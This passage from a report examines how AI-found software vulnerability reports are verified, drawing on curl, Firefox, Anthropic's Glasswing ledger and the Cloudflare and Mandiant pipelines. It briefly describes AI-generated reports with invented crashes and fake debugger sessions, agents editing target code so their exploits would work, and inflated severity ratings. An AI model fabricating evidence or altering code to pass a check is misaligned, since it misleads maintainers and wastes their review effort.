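Errors in grading the name have the reverse effect. If an agent guesses the right class without understanding the flaw and then fails to exploit it, it wrongly appears to know a flaw it can't prove, which inflates the gap. If a judge rejects a correct explanation because it differs from the reference, the agent's naming score falls and the gap looks smaller than it is.

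These errors may also affect weak and strong models differently. In PoC-Gym's basic set-up, the weakest model gained most from false credit, while Bulanek expects crashes to lower the strongest agents' scores most. If both patterns hold more widely, faulty checks make weak models look better at proving flaws than they are and strong models look worse. Benchmark designers could fairly easily reduce the second error by reporting crashed checks separately instead of counting them as failed attacks.

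## What software maintainers and bug bounty programmes see

When an AI agent reports a flaw to a real software project, the maintainers have to do the checking that a benchmark automates. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) points out that anyone can easily prompt a model to find a "problem" in code, but responding to the report takes a lot of time and work.

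### From invented crashes to accurate reports

curl is a good place to see how this burden has changed, because its maintainer Daniel Stenberg publishes a lot about the reports it receives. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), he put the volume at three or four security reports a week. Most didn't describe a security problem, and Lbath and colleagues put the confirmed share for that year at about 5%.

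Some of the false reports included false evidence. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, describes one with a function that doesn't exist, a crash that never happened and a made-up session in a debugger (a tool for inspecting a running program). The report looked like a confirmed finding, and only somebody who tried to reproduce it could tell that it wasn't.

On 1 February 2026, curl stopped paying for reports and left HackerOne, the bug bounty platform where it had received them. It has since returned to HackerOne, but its disclosure policy still rules out rewards. The policy also asks people to explain problems in their own words instead of pasting long AI-generated text.

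By October, Stenberg was calling AI-assisted reports "typically accurate and correct", though much too wordy (*ignore the slop*, 2026). Ending the rewards may have discouraged careless reporters, but the models also improved a lot over the same months, so it's hard to say how much ending them helped.

Accurate reports haven't reduced maintainers' work. In one unusually bad October week, curl received about ten reports a day, according to Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* (2026). That was roughly twenty times the rate of a year earlier. curl had just published 24 vulnerabilities with its mid-October release, and by 24 October it had confirmed another 13. Each report takes hours to days to assess, and the better ones take longer.

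Since 26 October, curl has told reporters to submit flaws of low or medium severity in public, and keeps only the more serious ones private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, hopes that more people will share the work, and accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit these flaws. The project also considered dismissing all low-severity reports. But the CVE system has an appeals process, so if curl refused an identifier for a real vulnerability, somebody else would assign one.

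### When a demonstration isn't enough

Many of the newer reports describe unexpected behaviour from strange combinations of curl's options. Stenberg objects that real applications are unlikely ever to use these combinations. The agent can demonstrate the behaviour, but fixing it would probably protect nobody.

A large batch of reports sent to curl on 5 November showed how often a demonstration can fall short. curl had joined OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service that searches open-source projects for flaws. Stenberg (2026) recounts in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the first email contained 45 claimed vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and 44 of low. The findings came with attempted proofs of concept, and many also had a suggested fix.

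Within a few days, curl had published 34 of the reports. It had judged that six were vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and 19 were not, with nine still to assess. Vulnerabilities made up 24% of the 25 reports it had assessed, though later decisions may change that share. The counts come from *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data and has followed Anthropic's results closely.

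An earlier batch had a similar result. Of the five findings curl received from Claude Mythos Preview in May, three were false, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*).

A successful run can show that a program misbehaves, but whether this is a security flaw depends on who can cause it and what the project promises its users. Benchmark designers decide this in advance when they choose which effects count as success, while maintainers of real projects have to decide it for each report.

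### What came with the 271 Firefox bugs

Mozilla had a much better experience with the same model, perhaps partly because its own engineers ran the search. It credited Mythos Preview with finding 271 of the security bugs it fixed in Firefox 150. In April 2026, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

Earlier experiments, in which models such as GPT-4 only read the code, produced too many false reports to be useful. The results improved once Mozilla let models write and run test cases, which allowed them to discard any suspected bug they couldn't reproduce. The basic instruction was to find a bug in a given part of the code and build a test case for it. This approach already worked well with Claude Opus 4.6, before Mozilla had access to Mythos Preview.

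The usual evidence was therefore a test that triggered the flaw, so most of these findings were confirmed. Nobody knows how many of the 271 could have become working exploits, because Mozilla generally doesn't build exploits. It rated 180 of the bugs as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. It gives the high rating based on predictable symptoms, such as a memory error that a sanitizer detects, and assumes that an attacker could exploit any such flaw with enough effort.

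A flaw can get a high rating even if an attacker would need another flaw to take over the browser. Firefox handles web pages in a sandbox, a restricted process that limits what an attacker can reach. Mozilla published twelve of the bug reports, and several describe sandbox escapes that work only if another flaw has already given the attacker control inside the sandbox. To test such an escape, the model could modify the code inside the sandbox to simulate that first flaw. One of the twelve depends on a second flaw that is only hypothetical.

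Mozilla does not demand exploits because doing so could lead it to wrongly dismiss a dangerous flaw, and because its engineers can use the time to find and fix more flaws. This seems sensible for a team that can repair its own code. Requiring a complete attack would often have meant combining several flaws before fixing any of them.

### How to read Anthropic's ledger

Mozilla searched its own software, but most of the projects in Anthropic's records received their reports from outside. Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give companies and open-source groups access to Mythos Preview for finding flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself, and its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) shows these totals for 2 November.

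| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Outside firms had reproduced and confirmed 1,862 of the reported findings. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 without that check and warns that they may include false positives. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked findings.

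Anthropic also keeps a ledger, a public list with an entry for each finding it has reported or plans to report. VulnCheck reviewed its 7,349 entries in November, and Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives the breakdown:

| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
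| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

The 5,276 entries in the first three rows are those left after removing duplicates and withdrawals. Many never had an outside check, so Poireault goes too far in describing them all as validated.

VulnCheck compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates, which makes the result look worse than it is. Maintainers can't be expected to fix unreported flaws, and Anthropic has reported only 5,087 to them. Anthropic counts 629 of those, or about 12%, as patched.

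The two counts of fixes differ because the 217 covers only findings marked "fixed" in the ledger, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out. The other 412 may still be in the period when Anthropic withholds details. VulnCheck notes that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between early September and November. Over roughly the same time, Anthropic's count of patched findings rose from 421 to 629, so flaws were still being fixed.

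A real flaw can stay unfixed because the maintainers have not read the report, are still working on a repair, or consider the problem outside what their project protects against. Zhang and colleagues met the same delay with the 23 flaws from their Android benchmark, of which the maintainers had patched only seven.

The unreviewed candidates may not all be real vulnerabilities. The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but they reviewed only 17% of the candidates, prioritising those that seemed most severe. The confirmation rate may be lower among the rest.

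Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines this rate to include duplicates and real bugs that the maintainers don't intend to fix, so it could rise while duplicates accumulated, which VulnCheck finds suspicious. A second report of a real flaw is correct but useless to the maintainer who has to read it. The 94.2% therefore measures how often the models were right, and is a much weaker guide to how often a report was worth sending.

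The models were less reliable at rating severity. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Maintainers who prioritise fixes by the model's ratings could easily start with the wrong flaws.

### Few AI-found flaws have been used in attacks

VulnCheck also tracks which flaws attackers have used. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had evidence of real attacks on 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities found with AI help, or 1.3%. This was about the same as the rate for all vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. By November, it had evidence of attacks on 2 of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic.

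These shares don't measure how many of the flaws attackers could exploit. An attacker needs only one good way in and tends to choose flaws that are easy to use against valuable targets, so many exploitable flaws are never used. Some attacks also go unnoticed, and users may install the patch before anyone tries an attack.

Timing also lowers the share. Among the flaws VulnCheck added to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026, the median delay between publication and known exploitation was 80 days, and many of the flaws published in the autumn haven't been public that long.

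It is also unclear what counts as one vulnerability in these figures. Mozilla grouped 316 internally found Firefox bugs, including the 271 from Mythos Preview, under three CVE identifiers, so anyone counting identifiers would record these separate bugs as three vulnerabilities.

The similar exploitation rates suggest that AI-found flaws are about as useful to attackers as other published flaws. This evidence is weak because there are only 14 cases and the rates are not adjusted for the kind of software or the age of the flaws.

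### Putting the proof before the report

Some security teams now try to do more of the checking before a person sees a finding. *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes how Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, does this for its own code. An agent that finds a flaw must first state who the attacker is and what the flaw would let them do that they shouldn't be able to. It must also supply a test that demonstrates the flaw on the original code, because agents sometimes edited the program to make their exploit work.

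Cloudflare uses ordinary software to check that the files named in a finding exist, and a separate agent tries to disprove the finding. Cloudflare treats a finding as fake if it has no working proof of concept, though in practice it sets some plausible ones aside for people to reproduce by hand.

Findings that pass go to a second system, which uses a different model to remove duplicates and check whether each flaw matters in Cloudflare's live services. This system can also write a fix, but a person must review it before it goes into use.

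By June 2026, the first system had kept about 12,057 of 20,799 candidates. Findings from another tool brought the total to 13,841. Cloudflare then removed 5,442 duplicates and 1,154 findings that were low-risk or assigned to the wrong code, which left 7,245 for its engineers.

Cloudflare's agents can also ask for tools they lack, and had done so 25,472 times. One asked for a machine running FreeBSD to finish confirming a flaw. Once a person supplies what is missing, the system runs the task again. Otherwise, a real flaw could look fake just because the agent had nowhere to test it.

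Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, recommends a similar order. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026) sets out a procedure in which the agent writes a reproducible test, which then runs automatically in an isolated environment. If the test fails, the team discards the finding. If it succeeds, an engineer checks whether an attacker could reach the flaw and how much harm it could do. The engineer is still needed because agents often prove flaws in code that never runs, or that only an administrator can reach.

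Discarding findings that the agent fails to prove is riskier when the suspected flaw is a missing permission check or a broken business rule. Czarniak explains that the agent often can't tell whether such a flaw is imaginary or the test was badly built. Mandiant therefore advises teams to focus agents on code where success is easy to observe. It also warns that paying too much attention to false alarms can hide missed flaws.

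### What the field data leaves out

Companies choose which results to publish. Mozilla calls its selection of twelve bug reports "somewhat arbitrary", and flaws that Anthropic's partners fix privately in their own software don't appear in the ledger. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) objects in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic asks for trust while withholding the details outsiders would need to check its claims. VulnCheck's criticism also deserves some caution, since the company advertises its own products alongside it.

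The number of missed flaws is unknown too. Cloudflare doesn't claim to know its miss rate, and its repeated searches still turn up new bugs.

Field data also lacks a control group. KIberblick, which runs its own small AI search service, says that projects have fixed 80% of its 120 reports. It credits this to checking each finding and including a proof. It sent each project about eight reports on average, nearly the same as Anthropic. But the projects and flaws were different, and Anthropic added more than half of its reported findings to the ledger after early September, so maintainers have had less time to fix them. Isolating the effect of proof would require sending similar projects the same kinds of findings, some with a demonstration and some without.
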